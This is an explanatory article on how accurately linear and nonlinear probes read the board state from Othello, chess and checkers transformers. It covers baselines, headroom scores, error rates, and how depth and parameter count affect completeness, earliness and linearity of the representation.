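# How board-state probe accuracy changes with depth and parameter count in game-playing transformers

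## Game-playing transformers, their hidden boards and the probes that read them

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models. It takes in a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and gives each possible next symbol a probability. Since 2021, several groups have trained transformers on game records instead of ordinary text. The records list only the moves from Othello, chess or checkers games, without showing the board or stating the rules. The trained models still make mostly legal moves, which raises the question of whether they represent the board internally. Researchers investigate this with probes, small classifiers that predict the contents of each square from the network's internal numbers.

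Most of these studies examined a model of one size. A few trained several sizes, and their results are evidence about whether deeper models with more parameters represent the board more accurately, or at an earlier stage of the computation. Those results are hard to interpret without some detail about the games, the networks and the probes.

### Predicting moves without a board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, the best-known of these models, in *Emergent World Representations*. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc, so a whole game is a string of at most 60 tokens. After each move, the model outputs a probability for each token. Training on millions of games adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the move that came next. In the larger of the two data sets, a program picked each move at random from the legal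 ones. These games contain no strategy, so the best possible prediction spreads the probability over the legal moves only.

A model cannot predict moves well just by memorizing past games, because Othello has far too many possible games. Li and colleagues checked this by removing every game that began with one opening move, a quarter of the game tree, from the training data. A model trained on the rest still made almost no illegal moves in games that were not in its training data.

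*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) explains that to make a legal move in chess, a model has to establish whose turn it is, locate both sides' pieces, select a piece that can move, and move it legally. All of this information is implicit in the list of earlier moves, and a person who tracks a game blindfold recovers it by updating a mental board. This makes it plausible that a model has an internal board, but doesn't prove it. Near the end of an Othello game, for example, most empty squares are legal moves, so a list of empty squares would work nearly as well as a full board. Finding out whether a model has a board therefore requires examining its internals.

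### The three games and how their records look

Othello is played on an 8×8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs occupy the centre at the start, and Black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in an unbroken straight line (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between the new disc and another of the player's own. All the trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. A disc never leaves its square, but it can change colour many times in a game. The game record lists only the square of each new disc, not the flips, so the colours have to be worked out from the moves.

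A player with no legal move loses the turn. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) point out in *From States to Dynamics* that the move list does not mark the skipped turn, so the same colour moves twice in a row. Whether the move number is odd or even therefore identifies the player to move in most positions, but not all.

In chess, a piece captures by moving onto an opposing piece's square, and the captured piece leaves the board. Each square is in one of 13 states: empty, or occupied by one of six kinds of piece in either colour. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained his models on games in the standard PGN text format, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The models receive up to 1,023 characters of this text, one at a time, from a vocabulary of 32. These three moves take up 13 tokens, counting the digits, full stops and spaces, whereas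 three Othello moves take up three. "Nf3" gives the kind of piece and its destination but not the square it came from, so a reader has to know where the knights stand. Toshniwal and colleagues used a different notation, in which a bishop move such as "f1b5" gives both squares but not the kind of piece.

Checkers pieces stand only on the 32 dark squares. A piece moves diagonally to an adjacent empty square, or captures by jumping over an opposing piece into the empty square behind it. Most official rules make captures compulsory. In *CheckersGPT*, Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024) trained a model, again character by character, on game records that number these squares, such as "1. 10-15 22-18 2. 15x22 25x18". The vocabulary had 17 characters. The entry "15x22" means that a piece jumped from square 15 to square 22 and captured the piece on square 18, which the entry does not name.

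### Layers, heads and the residual stream

The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length, called the model's width, is 512 in nearly all the models covered here. Each token's vector starts its own residual stream, which runs through the whole network. The network then applies a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to the stream without replacing the existing contents.

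A layer has two parts. The first consists of attention heads, often eight of them. Each head, working at a given token, assigns weights to that token and all earlier ones, and uses the weights to mix information from their streams into the current one. Heads are the only route by which information travels from one move to another. Some heads in Othello models, for instance, put weight on every second move only, and so collect the moves of one player. The second part is a feed-forward network (MLP), which transforms the stream at each token separately. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, write these two additions as a pair of equations. With layers counted from 1, and leaving out a normalisation step, they are:

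$$m_t^{(l)} = x_t^{(l-1)} + \sum_h \mathrm{Att}_{l,h}\big(x_1^{(l-1)},\dots,x_t^{(l-1)}\big)$$

$$x_t^{(l)} = m_t^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}_l\big(m_t^{(l)}\big)$$

Here $x_t^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at token $t$ after layer $l$, and $x_t^{(0)}$ is the starting vector. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into one score per token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Papers differ in how they number layers. Nanda and colleagues start from 0, as do Cao and colleagues, so their layer 5 is the sixth layer.

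The number of layers in a transformer limits how many sequential steps of computation it can perform. An ordinary program tracks an Othello game by updating the board after each move, up to 60 times in a row. An eight-layer transformer cannot do this because, as Nanda and colleagues observe, it would need as many layers as the longest game has moves. It has to compute the board from the whole list of moves in a few parallel steps, so it is reasonable to expect more layers to help.

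### What a probe is

To build a probe, researchers freeze the trained model, run it on many games and save the residual stream at a chosen layer. They also replay each game in a program to get the true contents of every square, which works because the list of moves determines the board exactly. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) bases a chess benchmark on this fact. Researchers then fit a classifier that predicts the contents of a square from the saved vector, and test it on held-out positions.

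A linear probe is the simplest such classifier. For one square it computes

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W x)$$

where $x$ is the activation (the residual stream vector) and $W$ is a matrix with one row for each possible state of the square. Each row defines a direction in the space of activations. The score of a state such as "empty" is larger the further the activation extends in that direction, and the probe names the state with the highest score. At width 512 an Othello probe with three states has 1,536 weights per square, or 98,304 for the board. Chess has 13 states and needs 6,656 weights per square.

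A nonlinear probe inserts a hidden layer:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 x)\big)$$

The matrix $W_2$ maps the activation to $H$ hidden units, ReLU sets their negative values to zero, and $W_1$ maps the result to the scores. The ReLU step lets this probe combine information in ways that a single matrix cannot, such as detecting that exactly one of two conditions holds.

A sufficiently expressive probe can learn the task itself, as Garg notes in *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), so its success may reflect its own computation more than the model's. This is a real risk in board games, because the activations carry information about the moves and the moves determine the board. A linear probe is less prone to this problem because it can only recover a board that the model has already encoded in a linearly decodable form, although it may still gain some accuracy from information that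 falls well short of a full board.

### Two ways to label a square

Before fitting a probe, the researcher has to decide how to label each square. The absolute colour encoding uses black, white and empty, regardless of whose turn it is. The player-relative encoding uses mine, yours and empty, from the point of view of the player to move.

A short Othello opening shows the difference. Black starts with discs on d5 and e4, White with discs on d4 and e5. Black places a disc on d3 and flips the disc on d4, which lies between d3 and d5. White replies on c5 and flips the disc on d5, which lies between c5 and e5. Five of the squares then have these labels:

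| Square | Absolute, after d3 | Player-relative, after d3 (White to move) | Absolute, after c5 | Player-relative, after c5 (Black to move) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c5 | empty | empty | white | yours |
| d4 | black | yours | black | mine |
| d5 | black | yours | white | yours |
| e4 | black | yours | black | mine |
| e5 | white | mine | white | yours |

White's reply doesn't flip the discs on d4, e4 and e5, but their player-relative labels all change because the turn has passed to Black. The disc on d5 flips and keeps its player-relative label. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert between color labels and player-relative labels, but Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes work much better with player-relative labels in Othello.

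Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, give a reason to expect player-relative labels in a model that predicts legal moves. The model must predict moves for Black and White alternately, and the rule for trapping discs is the same for both, since it refers only to a player's own discs and the opponent's.

The studies do not all use the same labels. Li and colleagues used absolute colours, as did the chess study *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026). Joshi and colleagues used player-relative labels for checkers. Karvonen also used player-relative labels, but fitted one set of 64 chess probes for White's moves and another for Black's. Within each set "mine" always means the same colour, so the choice of set already encodes whose turn it is.

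### Depth, width and parameter count

The size of a transformer of this type follows from a short calculation. Let $d$ be the width. The attention heads of one layer together use four matrices of $d \times d$ weights, which makes $4d^2$. The feed-forward network usually expands the vector to four times its width and then shrinks it back, which takes two matrices of $4d^2$ weights each. One layer thus holds about $12d^2$ parameters, and a model with $L$ layers holds

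$$N \approx 12\,L\,d^2$$

At width 512, the formula gives about 3.1 million parameters per layer, or 25.2 million for 8 layers and 50.3 million for 16. Published counts are close to the formula's results. Karvonen reports 25 and 50 million for his two chess models. Joshi and colleagues report 3.16, 6.3, 12.6 and 25 million for checkers models of 1, 2, 4 and 8 layers. Cao and colleagues report 25.3 million for Othello-GPT. The small excess comes from the token and position vectors, the output matrix and some constant terms. The formula does not include the number of heads because the usual design divides the same width among them.

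A transformer's parameter count grows roughly in proportion to its depth and to the square of its width. The early chess model of Toshniwal and colleagues had 12 layers at width 768, or about 85 million parameters. An 8-layer model of the same width would have about 57 million, more than Karvonen's narrower 16-layer model.

When researchers vary the number of layers and keep the width at 512, parameter count therefore rises in proportion to depth. If a 16-layer model represents the board more accurately than an 8-layer one, the cause may be the longer chain of computation or merely the doubled number of weights, and we can't tell which from this comparison. Doubling the depth at a constant parameter count would require narrowing the model from 512 to about 362, and none of the four families below contains such a pair. Hazineh and colleagues separately varied the number of heads, but that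 changes neither depth nor, in the usual design, parameter count.

In a fifth project, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, from GPT-2 to LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. The project covers a wider range of sizes but doesn't fill the gap, because the models also differ in architecture and the main comparison aligns their representations with one another instead of reading the board square by square.

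| Family | Game | Layers | Width | Parameters | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues; the random-game model is also the subject of Nanda and colleagues | Othello | 8 | 512 | 25.3 million | 20 million random games; a second model on about 140,000 human games, less a fifth for validation |
| Hazineh and colleagues | Othello | 1 to 8, with 1 or 8 heads | 512 (stated for the 8-layer model) | about 3.1 to 25 million, by the formula at width 512 | over 20 million random games |
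| Karvonen | Chess | 8 and 16 | 512 | 25 and 50 million | 16 million human games |
| Joshi and colleagues | Checkers | 1, 2, 4 and 8 | 512 | 3.16, 6.3, 12.6 and 25 million | 22,607 human games, or 16 million random games |

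## What a probe accuracy measures and how to compare models of different sizes

A probe's accuracy is meaningful only when compared with what the probe could score on a model that hasn't learned to track the board. A linear probe classifies about 75% of the squares on a chessboard correctly even when the network is untrained, so the same score on a trained model is no evidence that the model tracks the board. Guessing at random among the 13 possible states of each square would get only about 8% right, so chance is too low a baseline.

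### The random-weight baseline

The usual way to get a baseline accuracy is to run the same games through a network of the same shape with random initial weights, then fit the same kind of probe. This network has learned nothing about the game, so the probe's accuracy comes from regularities in the labels and from traces of the input that survive in the activations. Karvonen got 75.0% with an untrained 8-layer chess network and 74.7% with an untrained 16-layer one.

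Much of a probe's accuracy comes from empty squares. A chess game starts with 32 of the 64 squares empty, and each capture empties one more, so a probe that always answered "empty" would be right on half the board at the start and on 44 squares (69%) once 20 pieces were left. Other squares are predictable from the stage of the game. Early on, for example, a rook is probably still in its corner. Even an untrained network's activations contain information about how far the game has progressed, because the network adds a position vector to each token.

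Karvonen's results by piece, reported as F1 scores, fit this account. For bishops, for example, the F1 score combines the share of the probe's "bishop" answers that are right with the share of actual bishops it finds, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the untrained networks, the F1 score was about 0.82 for empty squares and 0.64 to 0.68 for kings. It was lowest, at 0.47 to 0.52, for bishops and knights, which tend to leave their starting squares early.

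Researchers can also exclude the easy squares from the test. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) uses a chess measure that skips pieces on their starting squares, because these correlate with position in the game record. The paper applies this measure to features from a sparse autoencoder, an unsupervised method for splitting activations into separate features. Under this measure, features from the first layer, where linear probes find very little of the board, reconstruct the board with an F1 score of only 0.01. Excluding the starting position and the empty squares lowers the linear probe's score only slightly, from 0.99 to 0.98.

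Nanda and colleagues tested a rule for Othello that picks the most likely colour for each square at each move number, based on 60,000 training games. It scored 61.8%, so the move number alone doesn't get a probe to 75%. The rest probably comes from detecting which squares are occupied, namely the four in the centre and every square in the move list. The attention heads of an untrained network still mix the vectors of earlier moves into the current one. With only 60 different tokens and 512 numbers per vector, a linear probe has a good chance of identifying which moves were mixed in.

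A short calculation shows how far this would go. In the random games that Garg sampled, always giving the commonest answer, "empty", is right 46% of the time. A probe that knew every empty square and tossed a coin for the colour of every disc would score

$$0.46 + 0.54 \times 0.5 = 0.73$$

It would get close to 75% without knowing the colour of a single disc.

Nanda and colleagues report a much lower baseline for their own untrained Othello network, between 34 and 37% depending on the layer. Answering "empty" for every square would score 46%, and a well-fitted probe should at least match that. The low baseline therefore probably reflects how they fitted or scored the probe, and it makes the gain from training look larger than it was.

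The random-weight baseline is worth measuring separately for each model size and layer, since it can change with depth. When Karvonen probed for the players' skill instead of the board, accuracy on his untrained networks rose in the deeper layers, which he could not explain. A more basic weakness is that a probe could beat this baseline even if the model had never computed a flip or a capture, because training may only make the list of past moves easier to read from the activations.

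### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg's method deals with this by asking what a good classifier could predict from simple information about the game, with no neural network to read from. The researcher declares in advance what counts as simple. The best accuracy from that information is the floor $F$, the best accuracy from the full input is the ceiling $C$, and the distance between them is the headroom. A probe with accuracy $A$ gets the score

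$$U = \frac{A - F}{C - F}$$

A score of 0 means the probe did no better than the simple information, and 1 means it recovered everything the input determines. The score is negative if the probe falls below the floor, which is a reference level, not a minimum. Garg states the formula for $R^2$, the share of variance a prediction explains, and uses accuracy instead for categories such as the contents of a square.

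The highest possible probe accuracy in Othello is 1, because the moves determine the board. The same is true in chess if the probe reads the activations at the end of a move. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* points out that partway through a move such as "Nf3", there is no clear true board to compare with.

Garg used three sets of facts about an Othello game to set the floor, each containing the one before. None of them involves working out which discs a move flips.

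| Information allowed | Floor, absolute colours | Floor, player-relative | Accuracy on occupied squares only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and position of the square | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.39 to 0.40 |
| Also: whether the square was among the last four moves, and who played it; its distance from the last move | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Also: whether anyone has ever played on the square, who did, and how many moves ago | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.64 to 0.65 |

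The floor in the top row agrees with the 61.8% that Nanda and colleagues got from nearly the same information. The bottom row is the no-flip floor, about 0.80. A classifier at this level is given the board as it would stand if no disc had ever changed colour, along with each disc's age, which helps predict whether the disc has flipped since. It classifies every empty square correctly and 64% of the discs, which gives $0.46 + 0.54 \times 0.64$, or about 0.81 (the difference from 0.80 is rounding). A model can get the remaining fifth of the board right only by taking flips into account.

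The choice of floor greatly affects how good a probe looks. A hypothetical probe that scores 90% on absolute colours recovers $(0.90 - 0.62)/0.38$, or 74%, of the headroom above the lowest floor, but only half of the headroom above the no-flip floor. A probe that scores 78% would beat an untrained network but still fall below the no-flip floor. Real linear probes for absolute colours also fall below it.

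Garg estimated these floors from 1,000 random games, using every square in eight positions from each game, for a total of 512,000 examples. He tried several kinds of classifier, and boosted decision trees scored highest for the no-flip floor. A linear classifier given the same facts reached only 0.76 on absolute colours, though it reached 0.80 on player-relative labels. Each floor is therefore the score of the best classifier tried so far. Garg adds that a classifier with rough rules of thumb for flips would raise it further.

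When two models of different sizes are tested on the same games with the same labels, they share a floor and a ceiling, so the headroom formula cannot change which ranks higher. The formula matters when the data differ, for example when one model has seen random games and the other human games. Garg gives an example from outside board games, in which small transformers pool the results of several noisy studies. On shifted data, the $R^2$ of a probe for the studies' total precision fell from 0.64 to 0.40, while the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The share of headroom recovered rose from 0.78 to 0.82, so the drop in $R^2$ is not evidence that the representation decayed.

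In board games the ceiling is always 1 and only the floor changes. In the first few moves of a chess game, nearly every piece is on its starting square, so the floor is close to the ceiling and the formula divides by a very small number. Garg had this problem with probes for the age, gender and education of a chatbot's users, where the floors were already 0.92 to 0.98. Probes only a few points below the floor got scores as low as −1.17, and in such cases Garg compares the raw accuracies instead.

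A low score can also hide a gain if the activations have lost some of the simple information while adding something new. Conditional probing checks for this by comparing a classifier that gets only the simple information with one that also gets the activations. The difference between their scores measures what the activations add.

*MetaOthello* (2026), a study of transformers trained on variants of Othello, rescales move predictions for a similar reason. The same prediction loss may be the best possible in a position with many legal moves and poor in one with a single legal move, so the study measures how much of the avoidable uncertainty a model removes relative to a random baseline.

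Garg gives no floors for chess or checkers. Comparisons for those games have to use the random-weight baseline instead, which does not show how much of a probe's gain over it comes from a better record of the moves.

### From single squares to whole boards

Square accuracy can make a board look more accurate than it is. Take a made-up probe that is right on 99% of squares. If its errors are independent, the chance that all 64 squares of a position are right is

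$$0.99^{64} \approx 0.53$$

so nearly half of its boards contain a mistake. With a square accuracy of 99.5%, the result is 73%. Half a percentage point per square is thus worth 20 points in whole boards.

In practice, errors are correlated. If a model fails to track a knight's move, the probe will tend to place the knight on its old square and mark the new one as empty, which makes two errors. In Othello, one missed capture can give a whole line of discs the wrong colour. Some positions are also harder than others. Nanda and colleagues found that probe accuracy drops towards the end of an Othello game, and that in a growing share of late positions no layer yields a fully correct board.

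Both effects concentrate the errors in fewer boards, so the true board accuracy is higher than the formula gives. Suppose half the positions are easy, with 99.8% per-square accuracy, and half are hard, with 98.2%, for an average of 99%. Even if errors within each position are independent, about 60% of boards would be perfect, compared with the formula's 53%. Differences in difficulty between squares lower board accuracy, but only slightly when per-square accuracy is this high.

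Probes with the same square accuracy can differ widely in how many boards they decode without error. An error rate of 1% means an average of 0.64 wrong squares on a 64-square board. The share of perfect boards would be 36% if no board had more than one wrong square, and 99% if every board with an error were wrong in all 64 squares.

*R-CNN-Based Chess Position Recognition* (2026) describes a system that reads chess positions from pictures, with 99.57% of squares right and 76.61% of boards perfect. If errors on different squares were independent, 75.9% of boards would be perfect, so this system's errors hardly cluster. The paper also reports results for another system, Chesscog, which has a square error rate of 0.23% and gets 93.86% of boards perfect, compared with about 86% if errors were independent. Chesscog makes about 2.4 errors on each board it gets wrong, compared with 1.2 for the first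 system. Neither system is a probe, but they show that estimating board accuracy from square accuracy by assuming independent errors can be nearly exact or several points too low. Researchers who need board accuracy should therefore count perfect boards directly.

### Error rates instead of accuracies

Accuracies near 100% are easier to compare as error rates (1 minus the accuracy). An increase from 99.0% to 99.5% is much smaller in percentage points than one from 80% to 90%, but both halve the error rate.

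Error rates also fit Garg's formula. With a ceiling of 1, it becomes

$$U = 1 - \frac{1 - A}{1 - F}$$

The fraction of errors left is the probe's error rate divided by the floor's. If the probe's error rate is 1% and the no-flip floor's is 20%, the fraction is 1/20 and the score is 0.95. If a second model's probe has half the error rate, its fraction is also half as large, for any given floor.

*Chess-World-Model* shows that such scores can come close to 100%. Its models train directly on the true board, so they need no probe, and an answer counts only if all 64 squares and 11 further facts (such as castling rights) are correct. On human games, its largest models, of four different architectures, score between 99.95 and 99.99%, so the weakest makes about five times as many errors as the strongest. On random games cut to the same lengths, the scores spread out more, from 96.60 to 99.03%. When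 every model in a comparison is close to perfect, testing on harder games is often more useful than reporting scores to more decimal places.

Noise matters more when error rates are small. Li and colleagues repeated their probing 100 times with different random seeds, and the standard deviation of the error rate stayed below 0.1 percentage points at every layer. A deviation of 0.1 points is negligible when the error rate is 20%, but it is a fifth of the error rate when that rate is 0.5%. These repeats also measure only the variation from probing. Two transformers of the same size, trained from different random starts, may differ by more, and *MetaOthello* reports training each model only once because of the cost. A difference between two sizes with one training run each could therefore be partly due to chance.

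### Three measures of a board representation

Let $A_l$ be the square accuracy of a probe at layer $l$ of a model with $L$ layers. Completeness is how accurate the best layer's probe is, and the error rate at that layer expresses it best:

$$e_{\min} = \min_l\,(1 - A_l)$$

A lower value means a more complete board. Which layer is best is less informative than the value, since several layers are often nearly tied. In the last three layers of Othello-GPT, for example, Nanda and colleagues measured probe accuracies of 99.4%, 99.6% and 99.5% with player-relative labels. Picking the best layer also slightly favours deeper models, because a 16-layer model has twice as many chances of a lucky score as an 8-layer model. Garg avoids this by choosing the layer on one set of games and scoring it on another.

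Earliness is the first layer at which the probe passes a set accuracy $\theta$:

$$l^*(\theta) = \min\{\,l : A_l \ge \theta\,\}$$

The layer number $l^*$ measures earliness in absolute terms, and the fraction $l^*/L$ measures it relative to the model's depth. Karvonen's 8-layer chess model reaches its peak accuracy at layer 6, and his 16-layer model reaches a comparable accuracy at layer 12. The deeper model needs twice as many layers, but both models get there three quarters of the way through. The layer number measures how many steps of computation the board takes, and the fraction determines what share of the network is left for choosing a move.

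Nanda and colleagues use a different measure of how early a probe can decode the board state. For each position, they find the first layer at which the probe classifies all 64 squares correctly, or 90% of them in a looser version, and then average these layers over positions. Their layer numbers are not comparable with those found by setting a threshold on average accuracy per square.

The linearity gap is the accuracy of a nonlinear probe minus that of a linear one, at the same layer and on the same labels:

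$$G_l = A_l^{\text{nonlinear}} - A_l^{\text{linear}}$$

A gap near zero between the accuracies of the nonlinear and linear probes means that the nonlinear probe finds nothing that the linear one misses. Both probes need to be trained on the same games, and on enough of them, because a nonlinear probe has more weights to fit and too little data can shrink the gap or make it negative. Models of different widths are also hard to compare because a linear probe has 50% more weights at width 768 than at width 512, which makes the wider model's probe more flexible.

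Two hypothetical models show how much the measures can differ. Both have the same width and are tested on the same games, and earliness is measured with the linear probe at a threshold of 98% accuracy.

| | Shallow model, 8 layers | Deep model, 16 layers | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear probe, error rate | 1.0% | 0.5% | Deep |
| First layer at 98% | 5 | 8 | Shallow |
| The same as a fraction of depth | 0.63 | 0.50 | Deep |
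| Nonlinear probe at the best linear layer | 99.1% | 99.9% | |
| Linearity gap | 0.1 points | 0.4 points | Shallow |

The deep model's board representation is more complete, with half the errors. The shallow model has a usable board three layers sooner, although the deep model reaches one in a smaller fraction of its depth. The shallow model's board is also closer to fully linear: in the deep model, a nonlinear probe recovers a further 0.4 points of accuracy that a linear probe misses. For this pair, the claim that the larger model has a better board representation is therefore true if "better" means more complete, false if it means more linear, and, if it means earlier, dependent on whether layers are counted from the input or as a fraction of depth. Which model is earlier also depends on the accuracy threshold. At 99.2%, the shallow model never passes, so the deep model counts as earlier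 no matter how late it passes.

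## Whether the board is encoded linearly, and whether size changes that

Whether linear probes can read the board from Othello-GPT depends on the labels they are fitted to predict. Probe results in 2022 suggested that they could not, but a year later linear probes fitted to different labels recovered nearly the whole board from the same model. A comparison of linearity between models of different sizes therefore has to settle on the labels first.

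### Linear and nonlinear probes on one model

Li and colleagues fitted both kinds of probe at every layer of three networks with the same eight-layer architecture. One network was untrained, one was trained on human games, and one was trained on random games. They labelled the squares by absolute colour. The table gives the percentage of squares each probe got wrong on held-out data.

| Layer | Linear, untrained | Linear, human games | Linear, random games | Nonlinear, untrained | Nonlinear, human games | Nonlinear, random games |
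|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

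The linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, and on the random-game model their error was only 5 to 7 percentage points lower than on the untrained network. Adding a hidden layer to the probe greatly reduced error only on the trained models. On the random-game model, the nonlinear probe's error fell to 1.7% at layer 7, and the gap between linear and nonlinear error grew from 10.6 points at layer 1 to 20.5 at layer 7. On the untrained network, the hidden layer reduced error by at most 2.5 points. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

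The human-game model is the same size as the random-game model but learned from less than 1% as many games. Its lowest nonlinear probe error, 9.4%, is more than five times as high. Differences in training data alone can therefore produce large differences in probe error, which complicates comparisons between models of different sizes that also learned from different games.

### The same model with new labels

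Nanda and colleagues fitted linear probes to the random-game model, labelling each square as mine, yours or empty instead of black, white or empty. They had 3.5 million games for fitting, but the probes converged after about 100,000 samples. They tested the probes on another 1,000 games. The table gives the percentage of squares each probe classified correctly. "Start" is the vector that enters the first layer.

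| Layer | Linear, absolute colours | Nonlinear, absolute colours | Linear, player-relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 62.2 | 63.4 | – |
| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 90.9 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 94.8 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 97.2 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.0 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.4 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.6 |
| 8 | – | – | 99.5 |

The alignment of the three columns is an inference, because the paper prints all three under the same eight layer headings but they can't all begin at the same point. The starting vector contains only the latest move and its position in the game, and a linear probe on it classified squares as empty or occupied correctly only 76.8% of the time. A probe that gets 90.9% of the whole board right must therefore be reading a later point. Hazineh and colleagues measured 90.8% after layer 1 of their own 8-layer model, and their later layers also agree with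 the player-relative column to within 0.1 points. The colour columns begin at 62.2% and 63.4%, close to the 61.8% that the move number alone gives, which is consistent with those probes reading the starting vector.

The linear probe with player-relative labels outperforms the nonlinear probe with absolute colours at every layer, however the columns are lined up. At layer 7, it gets 0.4% of squares wrong, compared with 1.7% for the nonlinear probe. Linear probes can also identify which discs the latest move flipped, with an F1 score that rises to 0.97 in the later layers.

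Hazineh and colleagues confirmed that absolute colours are the problem. Linear probes for black and white scored between 74.9% and 75.8% across all eight layers of their model, with the lowest scores at the last two. Li and colleagues' linear probes scored somewhat higher on these labels, at 77 to 80%, for unclear reasons. None of the linear scores for absolute colours exceeds the no-flip floor of about 80%.

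*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* reports that linear probes on chess models also succeeded with the labels "mine" and "yours" and failed with "white" and "black". *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* nevertheless fits linear probes to absolute colours, using the final layer and 50,000 games. A low score from such a probe could be due to the labels, even if the model represents the board accurately. The paper also trains some of its models jointly with the probe, which could make absolute colours linearly readable when they otherwise would not be.

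### Why colour is harder to read than "mine" and "yours"

A disc's colour depends on two facts, whether it belongs to the player to move and which colour that player has. Let $r$ be $+1$ for "mine" and $-1$ for "yours", let $s$ be $+1$ when Black is to move and $-1$ when White is, and let $c$ be $+1$ for a black disc and $-1$ for a white one. Then

$$c = r\,s$$

The disc is black when $r$ and $s$ agree and white when they differ. Logicians call this kind of relation an exclusive-or.

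Suppose the residual stream contains $r$ and $s$ along two separate directions. A linear probe chooses between black and white by the difference between two scores, which has the form $a r + b s + k$. This difference must be positive for both kinds of black disc:

$$a + b + k > 0, \qquad -a - b + k > 0$$

Adding the two conditions gives $k > 0$. It must also be negative for both kinds of white disc:

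$$a - b + k < 0, \qquad -a + b + k < 0$$

Adding these gives $k < 0$. No values of $a$, $b$ and $k$ meet all four conditions, so no linear probe can classify the colour correctly in every case, however accurately the model encodes $r$ and $s$.

Such a probe can still find the empty squares. Nanda and colleagues told empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy right after the first layer's attention heads. The linear scores of about 75% are only slightly above the 73% a probe would get by identifying the empty squares and guessing the colour of the rest.

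A hidden layer solves the problem with four units per square. Two of them add up to a score for black and the other two to a score for white:

$$\text{black} = \mathrm{ReLU}(r+s) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-r-s), \qquad \text{white} = \mathrm{ReLU}(r-s) + \mathrm{ReLU}(s-r)$$

If $r$ and $s$ agree, the score is 2 for black and 0 for white, and if they differ, the scores are reversed. Real activations are noisier, but the calculation shows how little a nonlinear probe has to add.

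Another solution is to keep the turn fixed. If a probe is given only positions with Black to move, $s$ is constant and colour is equivalent to "mine" or "yours". Karvonen's chess probes avoid the exclusive-or this way, with separate probes for White's moves and Black's moves. The exclusive-or probably also explains why a linear classifier in the no-flip floor scored 0.80 on player-relative labels but only 0.76 on absolute colours, because its inputs recorded who had played each disc relative to the player to move.

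The attention heads suggest how the model comes to use player-relative labels. In layers 3 and 4 of Hazineh and colleagues' 8-layer model, more than 99% of the heads attended to either the current player's moves or the opponent's. A head can separate the two by selecting every second move, counting back from the current one, without information about either player's colour.

Nanda and colleagues argue that whether a representation is linear depends on the label a researcher chooses. They imagine a model of physics with a neuron that holds the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it linearly represents squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law of gravitation. When a linear probe fails, the model may lack the information, hold it nonlinearly, or hold a closely related quantity linearly.

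### Whether a nonlinear probe computes the board itself

One objection to Li and colleagues' original result was that the nonlinear probe might be calculating the board from traces of the moves. Li and colleagues found that probes with more hidden units were more accurate, which they took to mean that larger probes capture more of what the activations contain. But accuracy would also rise if larger probes did more of the computation themselves.

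The nonlinear probe still got about a quarter of the squares wrong on the untrained network, which is some evidence that it doesn't calculate the board from the moves alone. Training might have lowered the error merely by making the moves easier to read, but the results by layer make that less likely. Nearly all the information about which squares are occupied is already available in the first layer, yet the probe's error kept falling until layer 7, from 11.3% to 1.7%. If the probe were calculating the board from the moves, the later layers should have helped it much less.

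To answer the objection, Li and colleagues also changed the activations until the probe decoded a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to match. Against the new board, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The probe had therefore found information that affects the model's moves, but this doesn't establish whether that information is encoded linearly.

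The player-relative labels settled most of the question. The objection was partly right, because the nonlinear probe did have to combine each player-relative label with whose turn it was. That takes much less computation than working out the flips over 60 moves, and a probe trained on player-relative labels doesn't have to do it at all.

Karvonen argues that an accurate linear probe shows that the model has computed a linear representation of the board, because the board is not a linear function of the moves. The probe's accuracy still needs to be compared with a baseline, since a linear classifier can do fairly well using information that ignores disc flips.

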